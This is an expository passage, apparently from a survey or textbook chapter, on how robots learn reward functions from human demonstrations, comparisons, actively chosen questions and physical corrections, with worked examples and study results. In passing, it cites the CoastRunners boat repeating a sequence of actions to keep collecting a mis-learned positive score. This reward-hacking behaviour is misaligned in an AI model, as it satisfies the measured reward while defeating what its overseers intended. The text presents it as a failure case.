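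Comparisons can also make up for a poor demonstration. In one variant, each question includes a third option, which is initially the demonstration and later the trajectory the user has ranked best so far. Starting from the worst of 100 demonstrations in the driving task, this variant learned as much from ten questions as the plain method did from well over 25.

Bıyık and colleagues argue that the demonstration should come first. A demonstration does not depend on what the robot asks, so it contributes the same information whenever it arrives. The robot chooses its questions, however, using what it already knows. After seeing the demonstration, it could still ask the question it would have asked otherwise, and it may find a better one. Demonstrating first should therefore never teach the robot less than demonstrating later.

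This argument is conclusive for a single question but weaker for a series, because the robot picks the best next question each time, which isn't always the best start to a series. The same paper acknowledges that choosing questions one at a time has no guarantee of this kind. Bıyık and colleagues also tested the order in simulation, with one demonstration, 15 questions and 100 random reward functions in each of four tasks. Demonstrating first was consistently but only slightly better.

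Palan and colleagues had 15 people who were new to the system teach a real Fetch arm to reach a goal while staying low and avoiding a block. Each person trained it once with five demonstrations, using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, and once with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. The researchers had chosen these numbers so that a simulated teacher would do about equally well with both methods. The participants then watched the arm work in a scene it had not trained on. They rated the robot trained with comparisons as better at the task and preferred that system for future use (p = 0.02 for both).

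Many of the robots trained on demonstrations alone did not try to reach the goal. They had learned too large a penalty for going near the block, which stood closer to the arm in one of the test scenes. The demonstrations had all come from one scene, and varied scenes can resolve this ambiguity. The study shows that the mixture beat demonstrations alone, but it did not include a robot trained only on comparisons.

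People did not find the mixture significantly easier to use, although many had struggled with the keyboard controls. The robot needed about 45 seconds to generate each question, or more than 11 minutes over a session, and several participants complained about the wait. One also found it "tricky to understand" what they were being asked in the comparisons.

### What a preference measures

So far, a person's answer has depended on the reward that each trajectory collects. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that this is a poor model when people compare short clips, because it ignores where each clip begins and ends. They propose that people respond to *regret*, which measures how far the behaviour falls short of the best the robot could have done. If V(s) is the highest total reward still available from state s, and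 actions have predictable results,

regret = V(start) − (reward during the clip + V(end)).

Suppose the robot at the coffee table loses 1 point for every second, 1 for each spilled drop and 10 for a soaked laptop. A person watches two clips, each two seconds long. In clip A, the cup starts level, four seconds from the person, and the arm tips it so far that the laptop is certain to get wet. In clip B, the cup is already tipping at the start, and the arm straightens it, spilling one drop.

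| Clip | Reward during the clip | V(start) | V(end) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: tips a level cup | −2 | −4 | −12 | 10 |
| B: saves a tipping cup | −3 | −7 | −4 | 0 |

Clip A collects more reward, because the coffee has not landed yet. If people compare rewards, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a probability of 0.73 that they prefer A. If they compare regret, they almost always prefer B. If the person chooses B and the robot assumes they were adding up rewards, it would treat the choice as evidence that spilling a drop is good, because the spilled drop is the only difference in reward between the two clips. Knox and colleagues use a similar example, in which one car speeds towards a wall and another escapes a crash with a scrape.

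The two models agree when both trajectories start in the same state and run to the end of the task, again assuming that actions have predictable results. Short clips usually don't meet these conditions, but the straight path and the detour do, so the earlier calculations hold under either model.

Knox and colleagues also collected people's answers about movements in a grid world. Regret predicted these answers better than collected reward did, and the rewards inferred with it led to better behaviour. They also proved that unlimited answers based on regret are enough to recover a reward with the same best behaviour as the true one, which is not always possible with answers based on collected reward. But they assume that people can recognise the best course of action, which is less likely in unfamiliar tasks. People may also judge luck differently. For example, buying a winning lottery ticket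 is a bad decision with a good result, and people's judgement of it could depend on how the question is worded.

Learning from comparisons still often works, even though most systems assume that people compare behaviours by adding up rewards. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation. If people's answers reflect regret, the robot learns how much each action falls short of the best one available, a quantity known as the *advantage*. The best action in every state scores 0 and all others score less, so a robot that mistakes the advantage for a reward still behaves correctly.

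This holds only if the robot learns the advantage exactly. If errors give a small positive score to a sequence of actions that ends where it began, the robot can repeat the sequence to keep collecting that score, as the CoastRunners boat did. An advantage also depends on both what the person wants and what was possible in that scene, so it may not carry over to a new scene as well as a true reward would.

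### Comparing on several criteria

People can find it hard to say which of two attempts is better, even when they can see both clearly. In one of Torne and colleagues' tasks, a robot puts toast on a plate. One attempt may use the gripper's fingers, which is unhygienic, while another uses the spatula but drops the toast. An overall answer doesn't show which of these problems mattered to the person, and different people may answer differently.

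Torne and colleagues instead ask for a separate comparison on each criterion, such as speed, hygiene or quality of plating. A single network takes the name of a criterion as an input and learns to score attempts on it, with the Bradley-Terry loss summed over all criteria during training. They use this network to score every recorded attempt on every criterion, then retrain π0.5, a published VLA, to reproduce each attempt's actions when the instruction includes that attempt's scores. To get good behaviour, the user puts high scores in the instruction.

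The table gives success rates on a real Franka arm, with 20 attempts per method on each task. Filtered copying means imitating the demonstrations plus the robot's own successful attempts.

| Method | Set table | Plate toast | Fold shorts | Cube in bowl | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 68% | 15% | 10% | 33% | 31% |
| Filtered copying | 65% | 30% | 25% | 29% | 37% |
| Overall comparisons | 77% | 10% | 30% | 19% | 34% |
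| Separate criteria | 94% | 70% | 55% | 81% | 75% |

On average, overall comparisons did no better than filtered copying, so on these tasks the gain came from splitting up the question, not simply from collecting more answers. For the toast, people gave about 1,480 answers on separate criteria over 295 pairs of videos, and the team collected about as many overall comparisons. Matching the number for the shorts would have cost too much. Separate answers were also nearly twice as fast to collect, because people watched each pair once and answered several questions about it.

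Keeping the criteria separate let a robot combine behaviours it had never seen together. In a simulated task, the demonstrations showed a nut being placed on the left peg both quickly and slowly, but on the right peg only slowly. When instructed to score highly on both speed and use of the right peg, the policy took about 253 steps, compared with about 392 for the policy that learned from a similar number of overall comparisons.

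The method is less open-ended than its name suggests. People wrote their own criteria only for the toast task, where they used 41 different labels. The team chose the criteria beforehand for the other three real tasks. The final policy accepts only a fixed set of criteria, and someone has to choose suitable target scores.

### Learning from bad behaviour

A comparison teaches the robot only about features that differ between the two attempts, so the robot needs bad attempts to compare with good ones. Robot datasets contain few bad attempts because developers who train by imitation usually filter out failures. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) argue in *Position: Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data* that this shortage makes today's reward models give scores that are too high.

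One study tested three models that score recordings of robots. The recordings came from RoboArena, a benchmark in which people run several policies on the same task and score each attempt. On picking and placing objects, the models ranked 72–77% of pairs in the same order as people did. For tool use, agreement fell to 52–62%, compared with the 50% that guessing would give. In a separate recording, a robot was told to lift a lid without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models still gave high scores, apparently because the motion looked like progress.

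The team then added examples of failure to the prompt of one model, GVL, which uses OpenAI's GPT-5 to score videos. Written descriptions of failures made little difference. Adding failure videos raised accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, and adding moment-by-moment scores raised it by about 10% even on pouring and tool use. This evidence covers only one model from 2025 and changes only its prompt, so it is narrower than the paper's title. The examples also came from the same kinds of task as the test, so the gain may be smaller on unfamiliar tasks.

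Tian and colleagues answer several objections. To the objection that pretrained models have already seen many accidents online, they reply that those videos seldom show which robot behaviours a person would reject. To the objection that cameras miss forces and touch, they reply that people judged the same attempts well without feeling them. Some researchers would rather use a reward model's uncertainty estimates than collect failures, but Tian and colleagues argue that training only on successes gives no way to measure how often the model mistakes a failure for a success. Others would write formal rules that a program can check. Tian and colleagues accept these as a supplement but note that they have been hard to extend to open-ended settings.

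It is less clear how many of the failures must be real. Tian and colleagues doubt that altered recordings of successes can replace the mistakes robots make in use. But *RoboReward* (2026) found that artificial failures helped a great deal. The team made them by pairing videos with instructions the robot had not fulfilled and by cutting other videos short. Without the shortened videos, the reward model's overall error rose from 0.845 to 1.075. On RoboArena, whose real failures were also in the training data, the error barely changed (0.806 to 0.813). Artificial failures therefore seem most useful for scenes where nobody has recorded real ones.

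Recordings of real robot failures are becoming easier to find. Liang and colleagues list two datasets that include them. RoboMIND has about 5,000 failed attempts by people operating robots remotely, each labelled with its cause, and RBM-1M includes failed and clumsy attempts among more than a million recordings from 21 robot platforms. Tian and colleagues mainly want laboratories and companies to stop throwing away data from the failures that already happen during testing and everyday use.

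## Choosing which comparison to ask for

Some comparisons teach a robot much more than others, even though they take a person just as long to answer. In *active querying*, the robot picks each question according to how much it expects to learn from the answer.

To choose a question, the robot first draws a sample of candidate reward functions from its belief, because the belief is usually too irregular to handle as a formula. For each possible question, it calculates how likely a user with each candidate reward would be to give each answer, and combines these probabilities into a score. It asks the question with the highest score, updates its belief by Bayes' rule and repeats the process. It stops after a set number of questions, or when no remaining question is worth asking. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018), for example, uses 1,000 candidates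 to score a pool of 500,000 pairs of trajectories. Most robots look only one question ahead, because working out the best series of questions would take far too long.

### Volume removal

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, treat the belief as a volume spread over all possible weights. When the person gives an answer c, Bayes' rule multiplies the belief in each reward function r by P(c | r). These probabilities are below 1, so some of the volume disappears before the robot rescales the belief to add up to 1 again. The robot looks for the question that removes the most volume even if the person gives the less helpful answer. The score is

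volume removal = min over c of E[1 − P(c | r)],

where E is the average over the robot's belief.

With two possible answers, the average of 1 − P(c | r) is the probability that the person gives the other answer. The score is therefore the probability of the less likely answer, which is at most 0.5. In effect, the rule picks questions whose answers the robot can't predict.

In the coffee table example, suppose β = 1 and the user is equally likely to be careful or hurried. A careful user answers "detour" with probability 0.73 and a hurried user with probability 0.27. These average to 0.50, so the question gets the top score of 0.5. If the robot instead offers the straight path as both options, either user can only guess. Both answers again have a probability of 0.50 and the score is again 0.5, although the robot would learn nothing.

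The rule does worse once the user has answered "detour". The robot now assigns probability 0.73 to the careful user and expects to hear "detour" a second time with probability 0.61. The score of the useful question drops to 0.39, while a comparison of two identical paths still scores 0.5, so the rule selects the question that nobody can answer.

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues proved in *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) that identical options always get the highest possible score under volume removal. They argue that the method had worked in practice because the optimisation is hard, so the search tends to settle on some other question before it finds a pointless one. But nearly identical options can score well too. If a robot considers every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second equally likely to be the right one, volume removal favours a question that splits the range in half. The robot might then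 ask whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, a difference few people could see.

### Information gain

Bıyık, Palan and their co-authors replaced the score with the expected fall in the robot's uncertainty:

information gain = H(r) − E[H(r | c)].

H is the entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. For two candidates with probabilities p and 1 − p, it is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p). At even odds, the robot's uncertainty about the user is 1 bit. Either answer to "straight or detour?" would move the belief to 0.73 against 0.27, which has an entropy of 0.84 bits, so the question gains 0.16 bits. A question comparing two identical paths gains 0 bits because neither answer would change the belief.

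The same quantity has a second form, which shows why the two rules differ:

information gain = H(c) − E[H(c | r)].

The first term is the robot's uncertainty about which answer it will hear. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the robot knew the person's reward, because the person finds the choice hard. The difference is 1 − 0.84 = 0.16 for the straight path against the detour, and 1 − 1 = 0 for identical paths. Volume removal lacks the second term, so it cannot distinguish a question on which users disagree from one on which every user guesses.

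| Question | Belief in careful user | Volume removal | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight or detour | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.16 bits |
| Two identical paths | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 bits |
| Straight or detour | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.13 bits |
| Two identical paths | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0 bits |

Bıyık and colleagues compared the rules on 100 random reward functions in each of four simulated tasks, including driving, tossing an object into a basket and reaching with a Fetch arm. Learning was faster with information gain in all four. It was still faster when the simulated users could also answer "about equal", which stops identical paths from getting the top volume score.

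They then tested the rules with 15 people on the simulated driving and tossing tasks and 12 on a real Fetch arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each rule, in random order, without knowing which rule had produced which question. People found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). In driving and tossing, they also saw significantly fewer pairs they couldn't tell apart, and they preferred the behaviour the robot learned from information gain (p < 0.05). On the Fetch arm, the difference in the number of pairs they couldn't tell apart was not significant, and the team did not compare the learned behaviours.

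### Stopping, and asking in batches

Every question takes the person's time, and later questions usually teach the robot less. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a penalty from each question's information gain, and the robot stops when the result is negative for even the best question. Suppose the penalty for a question about the coffee table is 0.10 bits. The first question would gain 0.16 bits, so the robot asks it. If the user says "detour", a second would gain 0.13 bits, so the robot asks again. If the user repeats "detour", the belief reaches 0.88 and a third question would gain only 0.07 bits, so the robot stops. If the second answer is "straight" instead, the belief returns to 0.50 and the robot keeps asking.

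They prove that this is the best time to stop. The robot can't learn more from several questions together than the sum of what it would learn from each one now, so if no single question is worth asking, no list of them is either. But the proof covers only lists the robot fixes in advance. A robot that waits for each answer before choosing the next question can sometimes gain by continuing, for example when the answer to a question that isn't worth asking by itself would show which of many others is.

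Someone also has to decide how many bits of information to subtract for each minute of the user's time. Bıyık and colleagues set this penalty by running 100 simulated users and noting when learning levelled off. On 100 new simulated users, the total information minus the penalties then came close to the best achievable. The penalty can also depend on the question. In one version, they made it smaller if the two trajectories differed mainly in a single feature, since people may find such a pair easier to interpret.

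The wait between questions, which several of Palan and colleagues' participants complained about, is a cost as well. In five simulated tasks, Bıyık and Sadigh measured between 79 and 189 seconds per question when the robot optimised each one separately with volume removal. They cut this to between 4 and 6 seconds by choosing ten questions at a time. (The comparison favours the batches, which drew on a pool of ready-made pairs, while the slower method searched all possible motions.)

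The ten highest-scoring questions may be nearly identical, so Bıyık and Sadigh build a batch by taking the 200 best and thinning them out. Their most successful method finds the two most similar questions, drops the less informative one and repeats until ten remain. In *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, Biyik and Anari (2024) choose batches with determinantal point processes, which are probability models that favour sets whose members differ.

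A robot that asks its questions in batches needs more of them in total, because it picks its tenth question before it gets the answer to the first. With real users, Bıyık and Sadigh's simulated car drove sensibly after about 70 answers, and their tossing robot needed about 100. But if the aim is to learn what a whole population prefers, different people can answer the questions in a batch at the same time.

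### Learning the path, not the weights

Information gain can lead a robot to ask about differences that don't affect what it will do. Suppose the robot knows that the user cares about laptops, but not whether the laptop weight is −2 or −20. With the length weight at −1, a user with either laptop weight wants the detour. If the two weights are equally likely and β = 1, asking "straight or detour?" is worth 0.15 bits, because a user with weight −20 almost never answers "straight", while one with weight −2 sometimes does by mistake. Neither answer would change the route, yet the question is worth nearly as much as the 0.16 bits for telling the careful user from the hurried one.

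Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, therefore score questions by the paths that the weights lead to. They work with costs instead of rewards and define regret as a ratio:

regret = cost of the robot's path to the user / cost of the user's best path.

To choose a question, the robot considers pairs of candidate users and finds the best path for each user. For each pair, it adds the regrets of giving each user the other's path, then multiplies the sum by the probabilities of both users. It shows the pair of paths with the highest result. (Knox and colleagues define regret as a difference, not a ratio.)

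To apply this to the coffee table, suppose every trip carries 1 extra penalty point, so that no total is zero. The careful user's total is then 2 for the detour and 3 for the straight path, a regret of 1.5. The hurried user's total is 1 for the straight path and 2 for the detour, a regret of 2. The regrets sum to 3.5. For the users with weights of −2 and −20, both regrets are 1, so the sum is 2, the lowest possible. The extra point changes these ratios but would not change anyone's choices, so the rule depends on the absolute size of the penalties, which comparisons cannot reveal.

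Wilde and colleagues drew 3,000 random sets of weights for a driving task to show how often different weights lead to the same behaviour. The errors in the weights were spread evenly, but the errors in the resulting paths clustered around a few values. In their simulations, choosing questions by regret led to good behaviour sooner than choosing them by information gain. The questions were also easier, because the options in a high-regret pair differ a lot in cost. They did not test the rule on people.

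Differences between weights can still matter in other scenes. If the detour were ten times as long, the user with a weight of −2 would want the straight path, while the user with −20 would still want the detour. Wilde and colleagues found that the error in the learned path predicted behaviour in new scenarios better than the error in the weights did. However, a robot that chooses questions using only one scene has no reason to ask about a difference that matters only in another.

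### Asking about what the demonstrations neglected

Information gain and regret depend on the robot's belief, so a robot that is confidently wrong will undervalue the question that would correct it. Suppose a user demonstrates the coffee task while concentrating on keeping the cup upright, and happens to carry it over the laptop. If this makes the robot 95% sure that it is serving the hurried user, it will expect to gain only 0.03 bits from asking "straight or detour?", compared with 0.16 bits at even odds.

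Merker and colleagues address this in their follow-up on neglected features. Their robot uses the method from their first paper to sort features into well taught, neglected and irrelevant. It keeps what it learned from the demonstrations about the well-taught features and holds the weights of the irrelevant ones close to zero. For the neglected features, it discards what it learned and treats all weights as equally likely. Most of the remaining uncertainty is then about the neglected features, so the robot asks about them when it chooses questions by ordinary information gain.

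The robot also names the neglected features and asks the person to focus on them when comparing the two trajectories. When it interprets the answer, it assumes the person did so and sets the rationality parameter of every other feature to zero.

The team tested the method in two simulated scenes with a seven-jointed arm. The arm carried a sharp utensil past a stove and a person in one scene, and coffee past a laptop and a person in the other. Each scene had four features that mattered and four that did not, such as the distance to an apple. The simulated teacher gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of the relevant features, which made 20 settings in all. The baseline also used information gain, but with the unedited belief.

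Without any explanations, the edited belief led to a learned reward whose top-ranked trajectories scored on average 13.0% better on the true reward after five questions and 11.3% better after ten. The largest gap was 30.8%, after four questions in the stove scene, when the demonstrations had neglected both the distance to the person and the direction of the sharp tip. But if the robot wrongly classed a well-taught feature as neglected, it discarded good information and started with a worse belief.

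In simulation, explanations made little difference when the demonstrations had neglected two features. With one neglected feature, explanations helped for the first few questions, but then the learned reward got worse. A person who attends only to the laptop can teach the robot that laptops matter, but not how to balance the laptop against everything else. The method also caps the overall size of the weights, so as the laptop's weight grew, the others had to shrink. Merker and colleagues suggest having the person attend to more features as the robot learns, but leave this to future work.

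They also ran a study with 12 people. Each person taught two versions of the coffee task with and without the edited belief and with and without explanations, answering ten questions per version in each of the four combinations. The initial demonstrations had neglected the laptop in one version and the person at the table in the other. The edited belief and the explanations each improved the learned reward (p < 0.001 for both). They helped about equally when used alone and most when used together, with each strengthening the other's effect (p = 0.002).

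Explanations also made the questions easier to answer (p = 0.002) and their purpose clearer (p = 0.026). People reported a workload of about 17 out of 100 with explanations and 25 without. The edited belief had no effect on workload. Explanations did not significantly change whether people felt the questions covered the important parts of the task (p = 0.113), and people did not significantly prefer any of the four combinations (p = 0.231). One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature, and another liked balancing the features without guidance.

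One argument for asking questions instead of collecting more demonstrations is that questions take less effort. The team therefore compared these ratings with those from their earlier study, in which 12 other people had guided the arm by hand after similar explanations. Physical demand was much lower for questions, at 3.8 against 31.7 for demonstrations (p = 0.002). Overall workload was 17.4 for questions and 24.2 for demonstrations, but the difference was not significant, and it shrank to 20.1 against 22.7 when physical demand was excluded. The study therefore gives no good evidence that answering questions took less thought, though with 12 people in each group, it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

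The study's conditions were also easier for the method than those in a home would be. Participants all worked from the same simulated demonstrations instead of giving their own, the robot always had the correct list of neglected features, and the researchers told everyone which four goals to pursue.

### Designing the scene as well

If there is no laptop on the table, a robot can't learn how a person feels about laptops, whichever trajectories it asks them to compare. *CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) lets the robot design the scene along with the question. Villin and colleagues had found that the choice of setting matters for demonstrations, and CRED applies a similar idea to comparisons.

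The method has two nested searches. The outer search proposes a scene, such as a new arrangement of objects on the table, and learns from previous proposals which kinds of scene give informative questions. In each scene, the inner search draws reward weights from the belief, keeps a varied selection and plans the best trajectory for each. It then picks the pair of trajectories with the highest information gain. In the coffee table example, the inner search would draw weights for a careful user and a hurried one, and plan the detour for the first and the straight path for the second. The outer search would look for the laptop position that makes comparing the two paths most informative.

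Tung and colleagues measured success by the correlation between the learned and the true reward across many combinations of features. With simulated users, CRED reached a correlation of 0.998 in a lunar landing game, 0.979 when carrying coffee across a cluttered table and 0.906 when planning delivery routes over different kinds of ground. It passed 0.95 within four questions in the landing game and within ten in the coffee task.

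In their user study, 25 people answered six questions per task with each of three methods. One alternative picked the most informative pair from random movements in randomly arranged scenes. The other used variations on the behaviour that the robot currently rated best, in a fixed scene. The table gives medians:

| Method | Correlation, table | Correlation, delivery | Ease of comparing (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
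| CRED | 0.97 | 0.78 | 6.0 |
| Random movements and scenes | 0.75 | 0.57 | 4.5 |
| Variations on the current best | 0.51 | 0.38 | 5.0 |

CRED's lead over random movements and scenes was significant for the delivery task but not for the tabletop task. People also reported less mental workload with CRED than with either alternative. Here too, the researchers had told people to prefer keeping the cup away from electronics and the delivery robot off asphalt roads.

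People judged drawings of simulated paths, so nobody had to rearrange a real table. This makes scene design practical, but only for tasks that a simulator can represent and that people can judge from a picture. The nested searches also require a lot of computation, which Tung and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

### Choosing questions for a neural reward

Information gain requires samples from the belief. Drawing them is easy when the reward has four weights, but a neural network has thousands of parameters or many more. A common workaround is to train several networks separately and treat them as the sample, which is slow. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, instead restrict the network to a much smaller set of variations:

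θ = A z + θ*.

Here θ is the list of network parameters, θ* is a starting point from brief training on a few answers, and z is a list of only 200 numbers. The fixed matrix A converts changes in z into changes in θ. The robot keeps a bell-shaped probability distribution over z and updates it after each answer with an extended Kalman filter, a method also used to track moving objects from noisy measurements. Each update uses only the latest answer, so the robot doesn't have to retrain on earlier ones. It can then draw 100 values of z from the distribution, turn each into a complete reward network and calculate information gain as before.

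Zhou and Biyik tested this on 12 simulated tasks, including walking robots, mazes and a robot hand twirling a pen, with 60 questions per task and computer-generated answers. The method predicted new answers as well as or better than four alternatives and ran about five times as fast as training five separate networks. The networks in the main tests were small, with two layers of 64 units, and Zhou and Biyik say it is unclear whether the approach will work for reward models the size of today's largest networks.

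A bell-shaped belief also has only one peak, so it suits a single person with consistent preferences. When Zhou and Biyik used answers from a crowd of people who disagreed, neither their method nor the alternatives predicted the answers well.

### Chosen questions against random ones

Active selection can help. Sadigh and colleagues found that it led to faster learning than random questions in simulated driving. In the mini-golf study by Bıyık and colleagues, the robot also learned more from selected questions than from random ones.

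But a poor selection rule can lose the advantage over random questions. Bıyık and Sadigh found that choosing questions one at a time by volume removal did badly in two of their five tasks, lunar landing and tossing. They suspect that the search got stuck on poor questions, though a better search could also have found the question the rule rates highest, which is useless. For rewards represented by neural networks, Zhou and Biyik tested three selection rules with five ways of representing uncertainty. Only information gain did at least as well as random selection with all five. The other two rules, which pick questions where the sampled networks disagree or where the predicted answer is most uncertain, sometimes did worse.

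The advantage also shrinks when almost any question is informative. Merker and colleagues had a real Franka arm carry a knife through a kitchen with a stove and a cat. When the demonstrations had neglected the distance to the cat or the stove, the arm still passed too close to the neglected one after ten questions, whether those were chosen at random or with the unedited belief. With the edited belief, the arm kept the knife clear of both. When the demonstrations had neglected the direction of the blade, all the methods produced similar motions. The available trajectories pointed the knife in many different directions, so the robot usually learned something about blade direction even from a random pair.

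Delivery routes were an exception in CRED's simulations: random movements in random scenes did about as well as CRED. Variety may also explain this, because the random movements did not have to reach the goal and so covered more combinations of ground. Tung and colleagues point out that people found such movements harder to judge, while simulated users don't have this difficulty.

A better reward model doesn't always produce better behaviour, either. When Zhou and Biyik trained policies on rewards from the five actively trained methods, the policies performed similarly, even though some of the reward models predicted people's answers better than others. They all did about as well as policies trained on the true reward, or slightly worse, so a better reward model could have helped little.

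Most evaluations count the questions a robot asks and ignore the time it takes to choose them. If a person needs 10 seconds to answer, a robot that searches for 79 seconds before each question gets one answer every 89 seconds. A robot with ready-made random questions could get almost nine answers in that time. Choosing questions in batches takes only 4 to 6 seconds, which removes most of this disadvantage.

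Most of the evidence on how much carefully chosen questions improve on random ones comes from simulated users, who usually answer according to the same noisy-rational model that the robot uses to choose its questions. The user studies by Bıyık, Merker, Tung and their colleagues on information gain, neglected features and scene design don't measure this improvement, because each compared one way of choosing questions with another rather than with random questions.

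In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on the accuracy of this model, because the method can avoid hard questions only if it predicts which ones people will find hard. Even with simulated users who fit the model, choosing questions by information gain led to only slightly fewer wrong answers than choosing them at random. If the robot assumes β = 3 at the coffee table but the person's answers follow β = 1, it estimates that "straight or detour?" will yield 0.72 bits, but the answer carries only 0.16.

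## Learning from physical corrections and takeovers

A person can correct a robot while it is working by pushing it, pulling it or giving it a spoken instruction. At the coffee table, someone who sees the cup heading for the laptop can push the arm aside, without demonstrating the whole task or waiting for the robot to ask a question.

The most common way to control an arm that people may touch is *impedance control*, in which the arm behaves as if a spring and a damper tied it to its planned trajectory:

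torque = K · (planned position − actual position) + B · (planned velocity − actual velocity).

K sets the stiffness of the spring, and B sets the strength of the damper. The arm gives way when someone pushes it, which protects the person, and then returns to its planned path. The controller treats the push as a disturbance, so the planned path still passes over the laptop and the person has to keep pushing until the cup is past it.

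In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction*, Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues (2017) treat a person's push on a robot as evidence that the objective behind the robot's plan is wrong, because people seldom push a robot that is doing what they want. If the robot corrects the objective, the person can stop pushing.

### From a push to new weights

A push acts on one point of the path, but a reward function scores whole trajectories. The robot therefore starts by bending its planned trajectory ξ_R into one the person might have wanted, ξ_H:

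ξ_H = ξ_R + μ A⁻¹ U.

U holds the push at the current moment and zeros at all others, and μ sets how far a push moves the path. The matrix A links each point to its neighbours, so the path bends smoothly and its ends stay in place. Suppose three movable points lie between a fixed start and a fixed end, and the person pushes the middle one. With the A that Losey and colleagues use in the journal version of this work, the middle point moves by μ for each unit of force, and each neighbour moves by μ/2.

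The robot then compares the features of the two trajectories and shifts its weights by the difference:

θ ← θ + α · (Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)).

Finally, the robot plans the best trajectory under the new weights and follows it with the same springy controller. It repeats these steps as long as the person keeps pushing. The weight update is the same as the one for demonstrations, except that the bent path serves as the demonstration and the features of the robot's current plan replace the expected features.

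Suppose the arm at the coffee table starts with the length-only rule and plans the straight path. The careful user pushes the cup sideways, and the path bends around the laptop. The bent path is a little shorter than the full detour, so its length feature is 0.8. With α = 1.5, one update looks like this:

| | Laptop | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Planned path | 1 | 0 |
| Bent path | 0 | 0.8 |
| Difference | −1 | +0.8 |
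| Old weights | 0 | −1 |
| New weights | −1.5 | +0.2 |

The straight path now scores −1.5 and the detour 0.2, so the arm takes the detour without further pushing.

The rule follows from the noisy-rational model. The robot assumes that people choose bent paths with a high reward but avoid large bends, which take effort. As with demonstrations, the exact probability requires a sum over all possible paths, which Bajcsy and colleagues approximate using the planned path. The logarithm of the probability is then θ · (Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)) minus a term for effort, which doesn't depend on θ. They add a bell-shaped prior around the starting weights θ₀, and the most probable weights are those that maximise

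θ · Σ (Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)) − |θ − θ₀|² / (2α),

where the sum runs over all the pushes so far. Setting the slope to zero gives the update. The step size α therefore expresses how far off the robot thinks its starting weights may be.

These shortcuts let the arm respond while someone is still touching it, but the arm keeps only its single best estimate of the weights instead of a full belief. In a small simulation, Losey and colleagues compared this approach with a robot that kept a belief over two candidate rewards. When the simulated person behaved as the model assumes, the normalised regret (the shortfall from ideal behaviour) was 0.62 with the shortcuts and 0.55 with the belief.

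A simpler robot could keep the bent path as its new plan without learning any weights. Losey and colleagues also simulated this kind of robot, with a cup and a laptop. Each push repaired only part of the path, and the person had to correct the robot more often. The robot that learned weights replanned the whole route and followed the person's preferred path by itself after four pushes. Weights also apply to obstacles the arm has not reached yet.

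### Do people push less?

Bajcsy and colleagues compared their robot with one that used impedance control alone. Ten people, all with technical backgrounds, supervised a seven-joint JACO2 arm as it carried a cup. The arm tilted the cup in one task, lifted it too high in another and carried it over a laptop in the third. The researchers showed participants the desired motion beforehand and asked them to get the arm to follow it with as little pushing as possible.

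People used less force on the learning robot and spent less time touching it, and its motion came closer to the desired one (p < 0.0001 for each). The effect was larger for force and time (F = 86.3 and 75.5, where F compares the effect with the ordinary variation between trials) than for the motion itself (F = 21.9). Participants also rated both robots from 1 to 7, with higher scores being better:

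| | Impedance control | Learning |
|---|---|---|
| Understood what I wanted | 1.7 | 5.1 |
| Needed little correction | 1.3 | 5.1 |
| Worked with me | 1.8 | 4.8 |
| Easy to anticipate | 4.9 | 4.7 |

The conditions favoured learning, because the other robot could not improve and each task required the learning robot to adjust only one weight, for a feature it already had. Learning is harder when a person's push concerns something the robot has no feature for.

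The ratings for anticipation did not differ significantly. One participant said that after a hard enough push the learning robot would "fall into another mode". Learning during the task at least makes such changes visible. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) points out that people can see how a robot interpreted a correction if it responds at once. If it updates in batches, they may not know which correction caused the change. People also learn what the arm is planning to do by feeling it resist. Losey and colleagues could have had it replan from wherever the person had pushed it, but then it would never resist.

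### When one push changes several features

The update at the coffee table also made the length weight positive, as the single demonstration of the detour had, although the user accepted the extra length only to protect the laptop. Losey and colleagues call this *unintended learning*. It is a particular problem with arms with many joints, because it is hard, for example, to lower a cup without also tilting it.

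The same group proposed a remedy in 2018. The robot assumes that each push is about one feature and updates only the weight of the feature that changed most, after scaling the features so that the changes are comparable. At the coffee table, the laptop feature changed by 1 and the length feature by 0.8, so the robot changes only the laptop weight. The weights become −1.5 and −1, and the arm takes the detour when the laptop is there and the short path when it isn't. The robot chooses the feature again at each moment, so a person can still correct several features during one task.

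In simulation, the two rules did equally well when the person pushed perfectly. When a noisy simulated person tried to lower the cup but tended to pull it towards their body, they had to correct the robot during an average of 5.24 time steps if it updated every feature, and 3.56 if it updated only one.

The results with real people were mixed. Losey and colleagues had 12 people correct the JACO2 arm in two tasks. In one, only the weight for the cup's height above the table was wrong. In the other, the weight for its tilt was also wrong. With both weights wrong, updating one feature at a time brought the final weights closer to the true ones (p < 0.0001). With only the height weight wrong, updating one feature at a time protected the tilt weight but corrected the height weight less well than the original rule did (p < 0.001). One possible reason is that the robot learned nothing about height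 from a push that tilted the cup more than it lowered it.

In both tasks, the one-feature rule moved the weights in the wrong direction less often. Participants also felt that they had to undo fewer mistakes (p < 0.01), though they knew which rule the robot was using. But they did not push significantly less, and the arm's motion was about equally good overall with either rule. The one-feature rule improved what the robot had learned by the end of the task more than its performance during it.

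### Pushes that belong together

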